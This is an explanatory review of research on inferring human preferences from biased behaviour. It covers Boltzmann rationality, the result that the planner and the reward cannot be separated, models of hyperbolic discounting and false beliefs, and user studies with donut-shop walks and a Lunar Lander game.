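# Learning the preferences of systematically biased humans

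## Why choices alone do not show what a person wants

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Social networks use it when they pick posts based on a user's past clicks, and AI companies use it when they train chatbots on people's ratings of answers. It requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and people often violate the usual one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. With a month of data, a program could predict almost perfectly whether this person will smoke tomorrow. If the program also inferred that the person values smoking over not smoking, it would be wrong, and checking its predictions would not reveal the mistake.

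Whether the mistake matters depends on what the system is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system for imitating people can work with a false account of their motives, as long as it copies their behavior correctly. A system meant to act on the smoker's behalf needs a correct account, because if it relied on those records, it would try to help by buying more cigarettes.

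### From rewards to choices and back

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of a task made of states, the actions open to the person in each state, the chances that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much the person values it. A *policy* specifies which action the person takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from observed behaviour.

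The backward step needs a bridge between the two. The simplest bridge is that the person always takes the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward function. Most work therefore allows for noise. The commonest way to do so is *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over every action a′ open in state s.

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of that action, meaning the immediate reward plus the later rewards expected if the person acts optimally from then on, with more distant rewards counting for less. The rationality parameter β sets how noisy the choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the chance of an error falls to zero. Between these extremes, larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones. With β = 1 and two options,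 for example, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if their values differ by 1 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

β has no meaning on its own. As Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes, doubling every reward and halving β leaves all choices exactly as they were, so choices reveal only the product of the two.

### Why random noise became the default

The Boltzmann formula is popular partly because many arguments lead to it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it for an observer who knows only that a person falls short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. If the observer picks the one with the highest entropy, which builds in no further information, the result is the Boltzmann formula, with a lower β for a larger ε.

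Economists reached a similar model by assuming that the person chooses perfectly but responds to passing influences that nobody else can see, such as a mood or a sudden craving. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if these influences are independent and follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices look to an outsider like Boltzmann noise, with a slightly different definition of Q. Pitis lists ten earlier derivations and motivations for the Boltzmann model and adds one more, which rests mainly on the principle that the odds between two actions should not depend on which other actions are available.

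The formula is also convenient because it gives every possible choice a probability under every candidate reward function, which Bayesian inference requires. Developers use the same formula when they train chatbots on human feedback, where people compare two answers and a reward model learns from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically fix a single β for all comparisons, which treats every departure from the person's real preference as uniform random noise.

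Jeon and colleagues equate Boltzmann rationality with bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and brainpower settle for good enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) takes the opposite view, because a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action, which is unrealistic for someone with limited brainpower. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the entropy argument concerns what an observer should assume when they know only the average size of someone's errors. It gives no reason to keep the Boltzmann formula once the observer knows that the errors are biased in one direction.

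### What a one-directional error does to the formula

For two actions, the formula implies

log [P(smoke) / P(abstain)] = β [Q(smoke) − Q(abstain)].

Suppose the person smokes on 95 days out of 100. The left side is then log 19, about 2.9, so smoking must have the higher value for any positive β. Changing β changes how often errors occur, but it cannot make the worse option the more likely choice, so an option that the person takes most of the time is always inferred to be the better one.

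More data makes this worse. Under the formula, if abstaining were the better option for the person, the chance of smoking on any given day would be below one half, and the chance of smoking thirty days in a row would be below one in a billion. An observer who trusts the formula therefore becomes more certain of the wrong answer each day the person smokes. Random errors would average out over a month, but a habit repeats the same error. A negative β would reverse the conclusion, and Jeon and colleagues include this case under the name "anti-rational". But it would also apply to everything else the person does, including looking both ways before crossing the road.

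The same weakness leads to wrong predictions when the observer already knows the reward function. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, yet the person takes route A four days in a row. The standard model still predicts route B for day five with high confidence, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier choices in the same situation. If the reward function were instead inferred from the person's choices, as in the smoker's case, the model would predict the consistent error correctly but get the reward function wrong.

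An observer could give less weight to choices that seem to reflect a cognitive bias, as Horter and colleagues do by lowering β for those comparisons. This limits the error, but any weight the choice keeps still counts as evidence that the person wanted the option they took. To recognize that someone who smokes a cigarette may still want to quit, the observer needs a different account of how that person's wants lead to actions.

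### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give that account a name and a place in the mathematics. They call it the *planner*: the process, biases included, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. In symbols,

policy = planner(reward function).

The planner, which turns a person's preferences into choices, could be Boltzmann rationality, perfect optimisation, or a tendency to give in to the nearest pleasure. An observer sees only the choices and has to infer both the planner and the preferences.

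Their first theorem is that, without further assumptions, we cannot infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy. This planner produces that policy from any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule any reward function out.

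The smoker's two actions are enough to show what this allows. Suppose, for simplicity, that the person smokes every day. The first three rows below apply Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" explanations to this case, and the last row is roughly the explanation the smoker's friends would give.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What a helper maximising this reward would do |
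|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, whatever the reward function | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Supply cigarettes |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Take the cigarettes away |
| Gives in to the nearest pleasure | 0 | 1 | Help the person quit |

All four rows predict that the person will smoke a cigarette tomorrow. The third and fourth both imply that the person would be better off not smoking. But the third row's planner minimises reward everywhere, so it also implies that the person hates the breakfast they eat and the friends they phone.

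Watching for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly, so that no further action could be a surprise. Watching in more environments does not help either, though it is the usual remedy for other gaps in *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function to within a constant, but the proof assumes that the planner is known. An unknown planner might ignore rewards in every environment, in which case observing more environments would not reveal them.

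Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show how badly a helper could do in the worst case. Whatever policy the helper follows, under some reward function it forgoes at least half as much reward as the worst possible policy could. Every reward function fits the data, so the observer cannot rule that one out.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a much more ordinary bias than ignoring rewards. In the paper, a user repeatedly picks among options that each succeed or fail with some unknown probability, and learns from the results. For example, a diner might remember every good meal correctly but remember half of the bad ones as good. A restaurant that serves a good meal 40% of the time will seem to this diner to serve one 70% of the time. An unbiased diner in a town where the restaurant really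 does serve good meals 70% of the time will behave in exactly the same way, provided both diners start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. A test that uses only their choices therefore can't do better than chance at telling them apart. This is true even though the observer knows how the diner learns and decides, because the observer doesn't know how good the meals really were.

### Why simpler explanations are not enough

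Armstrong and Mindermann's second and more surprising result is that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem shown in the table. Science faces the same problem all the time, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data, and scientists rule out the silly ones by preferring simpler theories.

The simplicity of an explanation can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can also generate it, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The degenerate explanations are almost as short as that program. Given a program for the policy, a few more instructions produce a planner that always outputs it, or a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything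 else. The planner for that reward function only has to take the action with the highest reward, which is a short loop. Preferring simpler explanations therefore does not rule out the degenerate ones.

Even if we ban degenerate explanations by hand, simplicity is not enough to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite. If we negate the true reward function and change the true planner so that it negates the reward function again before planning, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer.

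The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of human behaviour is the single character "0" and every rival is enormously long, but they would need to know the correct explanation in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as flipping a sign or taking a maximum, be short to write. That seems fair, but their result depends on what makes a language reasonable, which is an open problem.

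The other caveat is that Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the correct explanation is more complex, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong ones. Even if it is not, it is only about as simple as the wrong ones, so simplicity still does not pick it out.

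### Normative assumptions

Yet people judge each other's wants every day, and often agree. Hardly anyone who knows the smoker would propose the third row of the table. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some prior beliefs, not learned from observation, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*, and compare the need for them to Hume's point that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be.

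The same choice can come from opposite preferences. Suppose Alice calls a bet at a poker table. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to charm her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect the procedure in her head might get extra evidence by seeing whether she relied on her cards or his manner. But that person would still need to make assumptions to decide what each part of the procedure represents.

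Inferring preferences from choices requires assumptions about the planner, the process that turns preferences into choices, and three lines of work make different ones. Evans and colleagues specify particular biases in advance. Their planner may overvalue immediate rewards and hold false beliefs about the world, and they infer the strength of the bias together with the reward function. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people choose nearly rationally given their beliefs, but may be wrong about what their actions do. Shah and colleagues (2019) assume no particular bias and learn the planner from data. To do this, they need either some tasks where the reward function is already known or the assumption that people are close to rational.

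## Writing hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into the model

Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In both cases, getting the extra $10 means waiting one more day. When the thirtieth day comes, this person will switch and take the $100. Evans and colleagues use this example to introduce *hyperbolic discounting*, one of the two departures from rationality in their planner. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay d the weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means less patience. With k = 1 and delays in days, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today, so the person takes the $100. From a month away, the extra day hardly matters, and the $110 is worth $3.44 while the $100 is worth $3.23.

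Reinforcement learning normally uses exponential discounting, in which every step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor γ. An agent that discounts this way doesn't change its preference between two options as they get closer in time. Skalse and Abate (2025) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that no other kind of discounting guarantees this. They also cite extensive evidence from behavioural science that hyperbolic discounting fits human behaviour better.

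### A gym membership

Skalse and Abate give an example with three steps. At the front desk, a person either buys a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or goes home, for 0. A member then either exercises, for −16, or goes home. Anyone who exercises enjoys a benefit worth 30 at the next step. The person discounts by 1/(1 + t), so from the front desk, joining and exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

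which beats going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and going home is better. The smoker's case may have the same shape, if quitting looks worthwhile every evening and a cigarette is close at hand every morning.

The outcome depends on how the person handles the change of preference. A *naive* person doesn't anticipate it, so they buy the membership and then go home. A *sophisticated* person anticipates it and never joins, because a membership they won't use is worth −1. Skalse and Abate also define a *resolute* person, who sticks to the plan they made at the front desk and exercises.

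Now run the example backwards. Suppose an observer knows everything except the size of the benefit, E, and sees a naive person buy the membership and go home. The purchase means that −1 − 16/2 + E/3 was above zero, so E is more than 27. Going home means that −16 + E/2 was below zero, so E is less than 32. The same two thresholds fix what each kind of person does if nobody makes random errors:

| Benefit E | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
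|---|---|---|---|
| Below 27 | Goes home | Goes home | Goes home |
| 27 to 32 | Buys and exercises | Buys, then goes home | Goes home |
| Above 32 | Buys and exercises | Buys and exercises | Buys and exercises |

Only a naive person ever buys and then goes home, so an observer who didn't know whether this person was naive could learn it from the same visit.

With exponential discounting and random noise, either leaving was a mistake because the exercise was worth it, or buying was a mistake because it wasn't. The second explanation, that buying was the mistake, fits better for every β, and it fits best when the benefit is as small as possible. With β = 1 and no discounting, the visit has a probability of about 27% if exercise brings no benefit, and less than one in a million if the benefit is 30. An observer who relied on this model would conclude that the person gets no benefit from the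 gym.

Hyperbolic discounting may not be a bias. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, recount an older derivation in which rewards may vanish before they arrive, at a constant rate that the person does not know. If the person's beliefs about that rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that a reward survives until time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). Someone with these beliefs would be right to discount hyperbolically, but they would also learn from experience. If they joined the gym and found the benefit still available, they would lower their estimate of the risk and give the benefit a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Exercising would then be worth −16 + 20 = 4, so they would stay, like the resolute person. A hyperbolic discount curve can therefore be reasonable, and the evidence of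 a bias is that the person changes their mind.

### One equation for naive and sophisticated people

Evans and colleagues capture both kinds of person in one recursive equation. Writing R for the reward function, it is

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

EU(s, a, d) is the expected value of taking action a in state s, as the person judges it d steps in advance. When the person acts, d is 0. This value is averaged over the states s′ that may come next and the actions a′ that the person expects to take there. Choices follow the Boltzmann formula with EU in place of Q, so the model keeps the random noise and adds the bias.

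Naive and sophisticated people differ only in a′, the action they expect to take next. A naive person predicts this action as if they would still be judging it from a distance, at delay d + 1. A sophisticated person predicts it at delay 0, which is how they will actually judge it. At the front desk of the gym, the naive person compares exercising and going home at delay 1, gets −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 against 0, and expects to exercise. The sophisticated person compares them at delay 0, gets −1 against 0, and expects to leave.

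The planner's other departure from rationality is false belief. The person assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as 0.9 that a certain shop is open, and updates it by Bayes' rule when they see something relevant. They plan using these probabilities, even if the probabilities are wrong. Only their beliefs about the state of the world can be false, because the model assumes they know what each action does.

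A complete hypothesis about someone then has five parts: a reward function, initial beliefs, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount rate k and the noise parameter β. The observer infers all five together:

P(hypothesis | actions) ∝ P(actions | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis).

Evans and colleagues give each part of the model a uniform prior within fixed limits. They write the planner as a short program in WebPPL, a language that automates Bayesian inference, and enumerate a grid of possible values. Researchers can conveniently add another bias by editing the program, but they still have to think of the bias first, and enumeration suits small worlds.

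### Donuts and vegetarian food

The test cases are walks through a small neighbourhood with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting up close but disappointing afterwards.

Alice sets off along the shortest path to the cafe but stops at a Donut Store on the way and eats there. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. If she knows the neighbourhood and the branches are identical, the model leaves two explanations, that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by so much that she could walk past the donuts. The reasoning is the same as in the gym argument, and it puts both an upper and a lower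 limit on how much more she values the cafe.

Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donuts. A sophisticated person would do this if she valued the cafe enough to set out for it, but discounted the future steeply enough that she would give in to the donuts if she passed them. She could safely take the short route if she valued the cafe very highly, and would go straight for a donut if she valued it little.

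But suppose the Noodle Shop is on Beth's route but closed, and that she may not have known this. She may have set out to eat noodles and settled for the cafe. Her walk is evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if she thought the shop was closed. The model assigns a probability to each of these combinations of belief and preference, which seems right given how little we can learn from one walk.

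In the last case, the same person eats at the Donut Store twice and, after a detour like Beth's, at the cafe once. The model gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the cafe, or higher if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. Without time inconsistency, the model gives a higher probability to a preference for the Donut Store, and the detour becomes an unexplained error.

### Checking the answers against human judges

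Alice and Beth are fictional characters who can't report their preferences, so Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. They assumed that people are good at interpreting each other's behavior in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood, and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Since the earlier walks had already suggested the preference, the result mainly shows that people recognise temptation when they know what someone prefers.

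In the second experiment, 31 subjects saw Alice's walk and 40 saw Beth's, with no earlier walks and no assurance that the walker knew what was open. They wrote explanations in their own words. For each walk, the same three explanations ranked highest for the model and the subjects. With only a single walk to go on, both ranked temptation below false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as Alice not knowing that the nearer Donut Store was open or liking the other one more. The model ranks temptation low because it explains the walk only within a narrow range of rewards.

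The third experiment is the closest to the question of this report, because it asked 50 subjects what the person who ate donuts twice and visited the cafe once really preferred. Fifty-four per cent said the cafe, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error is 7 points, so the interval includes 50%. If each subject gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. The result is still evidence that people don't simply count choices, since nearly everyone would then have answered donuts. It is weak evidence that people take the bias into account when they infer the preference. Some subjects may also have had views about donuts and vegetarian food before they saw any walks, whereas the model started with uniform priors.

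Agreement with human judges can show that a model includes the assumptions people use to interpret each other. This is useful because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that those assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour alone. But agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. If most people wrongly believed that nobody really wants a donut for lunch, a model built on the same belief would pass the test. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority for further work.

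### Simulated people whose rewards are known

One alternative is to simulate the people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, do this because the real reward functions of human subjects are unknown, and any method of measuring them would need its own assumptions about bias. They start from the Bellman update, the standard calculation behind optimal planning:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

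The Bellman update calculates the value V of each state from the states that might follow it, and repeating the update until the values settle gives the optimal plan. Chan and colleagues simulate biased people by changing one part of the update at a time.

| Part of the update | Biases that come from changing it |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, an illusion of control over chance events |
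| Reward R | Feeling losses more than gains, and large amounts less than in proportion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Short planning horizons, steep discounting, hyperbolic discounting |

Each simulated person then acted in 20 small random environments, and an observer saw up to 30 of that person's actions. The observer assigned probabilities to 64 possible reward functions and scored higher the more probability it gave to the true one.

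When the observer assumed Boltzmann noise but the person had some other bias, the results were very poor, and the observer could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a person on a grid plans only four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. The Boltzmann observer infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

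Surprisingly, when the observer knew the exact bias, every bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses could, at some strength, make a person's preferences easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars in the same way however much they like speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead does the same if they care little about speed, but tries to overtake by going off the road if they care a lot. Given four possible tastes for speed, the observer assigned the true one a probability of about 50% after watching the short-sighted driver, compared with about 25%, no better than guessing, after watching the far-sighted one.

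Part of this advantage comes from comparing biased people with perfectly rational ones. Boltzmann noise also beat perfect rationality, because how often people choose the worse option indicates how much better the other one is, and perfectly rational people never make that error. But the best settings for optimism and the illusion of control beat the best setting for noise.

An observer might know that someone is short-sighted without knowing how short-sighted. Chan and colleagues found that knowing only the type of bias was often enough to do much better than the Boltzmann model. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited horizon and a steep discount rate, was better than assuming noise. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one required a precise model of the bias. Each simulated person had a single bias from a known list, whereas real people have several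 at once, some of which nobody has described yet.

### Real people and practical systems

Observers can estimate the strength of a bias from behaviour instead of assuming it. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a method for estimating the parameters of a discount function from decisions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study human subjects in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Instead of assuming unlimited foresight, they model people as looking a limited number of steps ahead, and let that number depend on the situation. On new episodes of a street-crossing game with 52 participants, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65%. In a driving game with 47 participants, it rose from 63% to 72%.

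These gains in predicting behaviour are sizeable, but the smoker's case shows that predicting what someone does can be very different from knowing what they want. Kim and colleagues report that the reward function they inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method. The better account of planning improved the predictions but apparently did not change the inferred preferences of the participants.

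A more accurate model of the bias can even make a system less useful. Moore and colleagues simulated an app that nudges people towards a distant goal, such as keeping up their physical therapy. The people discounted hyperbolically, and the app had their k but had to learn how their actions led from one state to another. An app that treated them as exponential discounters with γ = 1/(1 + k) did better than one that modelled the hyperbolic curve. The hyperbolic app predicted people's values more accurately, but its errors made it miss more of the moments when they needed a nudge. When the hyperbolic app had the true transition probabilities, it performed as well as an app with full information.

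This is a reason to keep models simple when data are scarce, at least for nudging, but it is less clear that it applies to learning preferences. For the gym, the substitute discount factor is 1/2, which correctly predicts that a member will go home but also predicts that nobody will join. That second prediction is tolerable in an app that identifies who needs encouragement, but an observer trying to infer the benefit of exercise would again have to treat joining as a mistake. Moore and colleagues did not model changes of preference, tested only small simulated tasks, and left inverse reinforcement learning as an open question.

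### What the right discounting model leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that the correct discounting model, the correct β and unlimited data are not generally enough for an observer to work out what the person should do if they discounted exponentially. A helper would want to work this out, because exponential discounting is the only kind that yields a plan the person won't later want to abandon.

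The gym example shows how the problem arises when all the rewards are unknown. Suppose a second customer enjoys signing up (a reward of 1), finds exercise slightly unpleasant (−1.5) and gets little out of it (1). Like the original customer, they are naive and discount by 1/(1 + t). At the front desk, joining is worth 1 to the original customer because they expect to exercise, and 1 to the second because they like signing up. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −1 to both (−16 + 30/2 for the original customer and −1.5 + 1/2 for the second). They will therefore join and leave with the same probabilities, whatever β is. But a helper who does not discount should get the original customer to exercise, for a gain of 14, and let the second go home, because exercising would leave them 0.5 worse off.

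Skalse and Abate's theorem says that every reward function has a rival of this kind, one that produces identical behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. It holds under these conditions:

- The environment is finite, every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and the person's actions have some influence on where they end up. Endless tasks are excluded because hyperbolic discounting can give them infinite value.
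- The person is a resolute, naive or sophisticated planner with Boltzmann noise.
- The helper's γ differs from the weight that the person gives to a reward one step away. For a hyperbolic discounter that weight is 1/(1 + k), the same value that Moore and colleagues used. A second theorem covers this case too, but only for some environments.

This can happen even if the person is rational, because the theorem also applies to someone who discounts exponentially with a different γ from the helper's. The difficulty comes from planning as if the person were more or less patient than their behavior showed.

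The theorem also doesn't address how plausible the rival reward function is. An observer with good reason to think that nobody enjoys buying gym memberships could dismiss the second customer, though that assumption about people doesn't come from the data. The theorem also covers behaviour in only a single environment. If the benefit of exercise came one step later, exercising would be worth −6 to the first customer and about −1.2 to the second, and an observer who watched them in both gyms could tell them apart.

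## Inferring a person's false beliefs about how actions work

Someone steering a small sailing boat for the first time will often push the tiller, the handle that turns the rudder, towards the bank they want to reach, which turns the boat the other way. An observer who assumes the person knows how a tiller works will infer that they wanted the opposite bank.

Evans and colleagues' planner can't represent this mistake. It allows for false beliefs about facts, such as whether the Noodle Shop is open, but it assumes that people know what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop that assumption. They propose that behaviour that looks poor may be nearly optimal under the person's *internal dynamics*, which are the person's beliefs about how actions change the world. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have braked at the right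 moment for a dry road.

Someone who finds the Noodle Shop closed stops believing that it is open. A false belief about how a boat steers lasts longer, and it affects every push of the tiller, whichever bank the person wants to reach. An observer can therefore estimate this belief from trips with a known destination, then use it to work out where the person wants to go on other trips.

### From known goals to unknown ones

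Suppose an instructor asks the beginner to reach the left bank, and doing so is worth 2 more to them than reaching the right bank. Let q be the probability that the beginner gives to the boat going the way they push the tiller. If one push settles the matter and β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

log [P(push left) / P(push right)] = 2(2q − 1).

If the beginner pushes left 88% of the time, the left side of the equation is about 2, so q is about 1, which means they are sure that the boat goes the way they push. If they later push right 88% of the time with no instructor, they want the right bank, given that belief. An observer who assumed the beginner knew how a tiller really works (q = 0) would infer that they want the left bank.

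This works only because the first goal was known. If the left bank were worth an unknown amount r more than the right, we could infer from the pushes only that r(2q − 1) = 2. Solutions include r = 2 with q = 1, r = 4 with q = 3/4, and r = −2 with q = 0. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that one cannot separate the planner from the reward function using behaviour alone. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct internal dynamics too hard to learn.

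Most tasks take many steps, and the value of an action then depends on where the person expects to be afterwards. Reddy and colleagues express this with the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a),

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), with the sum running over every action a open in state s.

T, the internal dynamics, is the probability the person assigns to reaching state s′ after taking action a. The ordinary Bellman update takes the maximum over actions, while the soft version takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Rawat and Rust explain this soft value as the average value of the best option when the person's passing moods and cravings are included. Two options worth 0 each have a soft value of log 2, about 0.69, because the person can take whichever one appeals more at the time.

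The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Record what the person does on several tasks with known reward functions.
2. Give each task its own table or neural network for Q, and give all the tasks a single shared T.
3. Calculate a cost, −Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)². The first sum is large if Q makes the observed actions improbable. In the second, δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and ρ sets how heavily to penalise it.
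4. Adjust Q and T together until the cost stops falling.
5. On a new task, run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the learned T in place of the real dynamics.

Without the penalty, Q could fit the actions perfectly with any T. The penalty keeps Q close to the values that someone with the known rewards and the beliefs T would have. Tasks with continuous positions and speeds have infinitely many states, so Reddy and colleagues check the equation at a random sample of them.

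### Why one task is not enough

The boat example has one unknown belief, so one task is enough to find it. In richer tasks, more than one belief can explain the same behavior. Suppose a person on a grid is trying to reach a square some way to their right, and keeps pressing "left". They may believe that "left" moves them one square to the right, or that it takes them straight to the target. Either belief would explain why they press it. Reddy and colleagues warn that with a single training task, the algorithm may settle on internal dynamics in which the next state is always the best one for that task.

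A second task can rule out the possibility that the person believes the "left" button takes them to the old target. If the new target is halfway to the old one and they still press "left", they can't hold that belief, because they would expect to overshoot.

Reddy and colleagues also try a prior called *action intent*. It assumes that the person expects a result that some real action could produce, so their mistake is about which action produces it:

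T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a′) f(a′ | s, a), with the sum running over every action a′.

Here f(a′ | s, a) is the probability that someone who presses a in state s intends the effect that a′ really has. On a grid of 49 squares, this limits the results a person can expect from a button to the four squares that the real buttons can reach. It excludes the jump to the target, but also any other belief that a button does something no real button can do.

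### Simulated users with scrambled controls

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. Each of the 49 squares on a 7×7 grid was the target of a separate task. One user confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere. Another confused them differently depending on the square, and might think "left" moved down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half.

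With 1,000 demonstrations per training task, the algorithm learned what the users believed about how actions work, and its accuracy rose with the number of tasks. It did better when the users' false belief was the same everywhere. The action intent prior helped in that case but had mixed effects when the false belief varied.

A third user moved a point towards a target using arrow keys. The keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user believed they set its velocity and that there was no inertia. This is an exaggerated form of a mistake people make when judging how projectiles move. The user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia. The action intent prior would not have helped here, because no key press actually stops a moving point instantly.

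The test closest to preference inference used the grid again, with the buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere. An observer inferred a reward function from the user's misguided behaviour, and Reddy and colleagues measured how much true reward a policy that maximised that function would collect. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the rewards. The same method recovered them accurately when it used the learned internal dynamics instead.

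They also compared this with learning the rewards and the internal dynamics at the same time, using a method adapted from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). That paper's experiments assumed that the person's beliefs were correct. The adapted version beat guessing but did much worse than learning the beliefs first. We would expect this from the boat example, since the tasks with known rewards provide information that the later behaviour doesn't.

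Other researchers have added assumptions so that they can infer a person's rewards and beliefs about dynamics together. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts a prior on the person's beliefs about the dynamics, whose parameter λ sets how accurate the observer expects those beliefs to be. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) uses a related method to recover the rewards and assumed dynamics of a simulated agent that sees only part of its surroundings. These methods can work if their assumptions are right, but someone has to choose λ in the first method, and the person's behaviour can't fully justify the choice.

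### The Lunar Lander study

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate training task. After a short practice, each person played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players.

The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues searched for the settings under which people's unassisted play would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. Forces are smaller in a slower game, which matches the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity and so kept hitting the ground.

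The assistance used this result without inferring a reward function. Each time the player pressed a button, the computer used the slower physics to predict where the player expected the craft to be next. It then took whichever real action would bring the craft closest to that point.

With assistance, people landed significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33). F compares the difference between conditions with how much that difference varied across players, and values this large would be very unlikely if assistance did nothing (p < 0.0001 for both). Players also took 84 actions a minute with assistance, up from 18 without it, which helped them keep the craft stable. When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 2.75 out of 7 without assistance and 5.25 with it, although only the unassisted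 game did exactly what they pressed.

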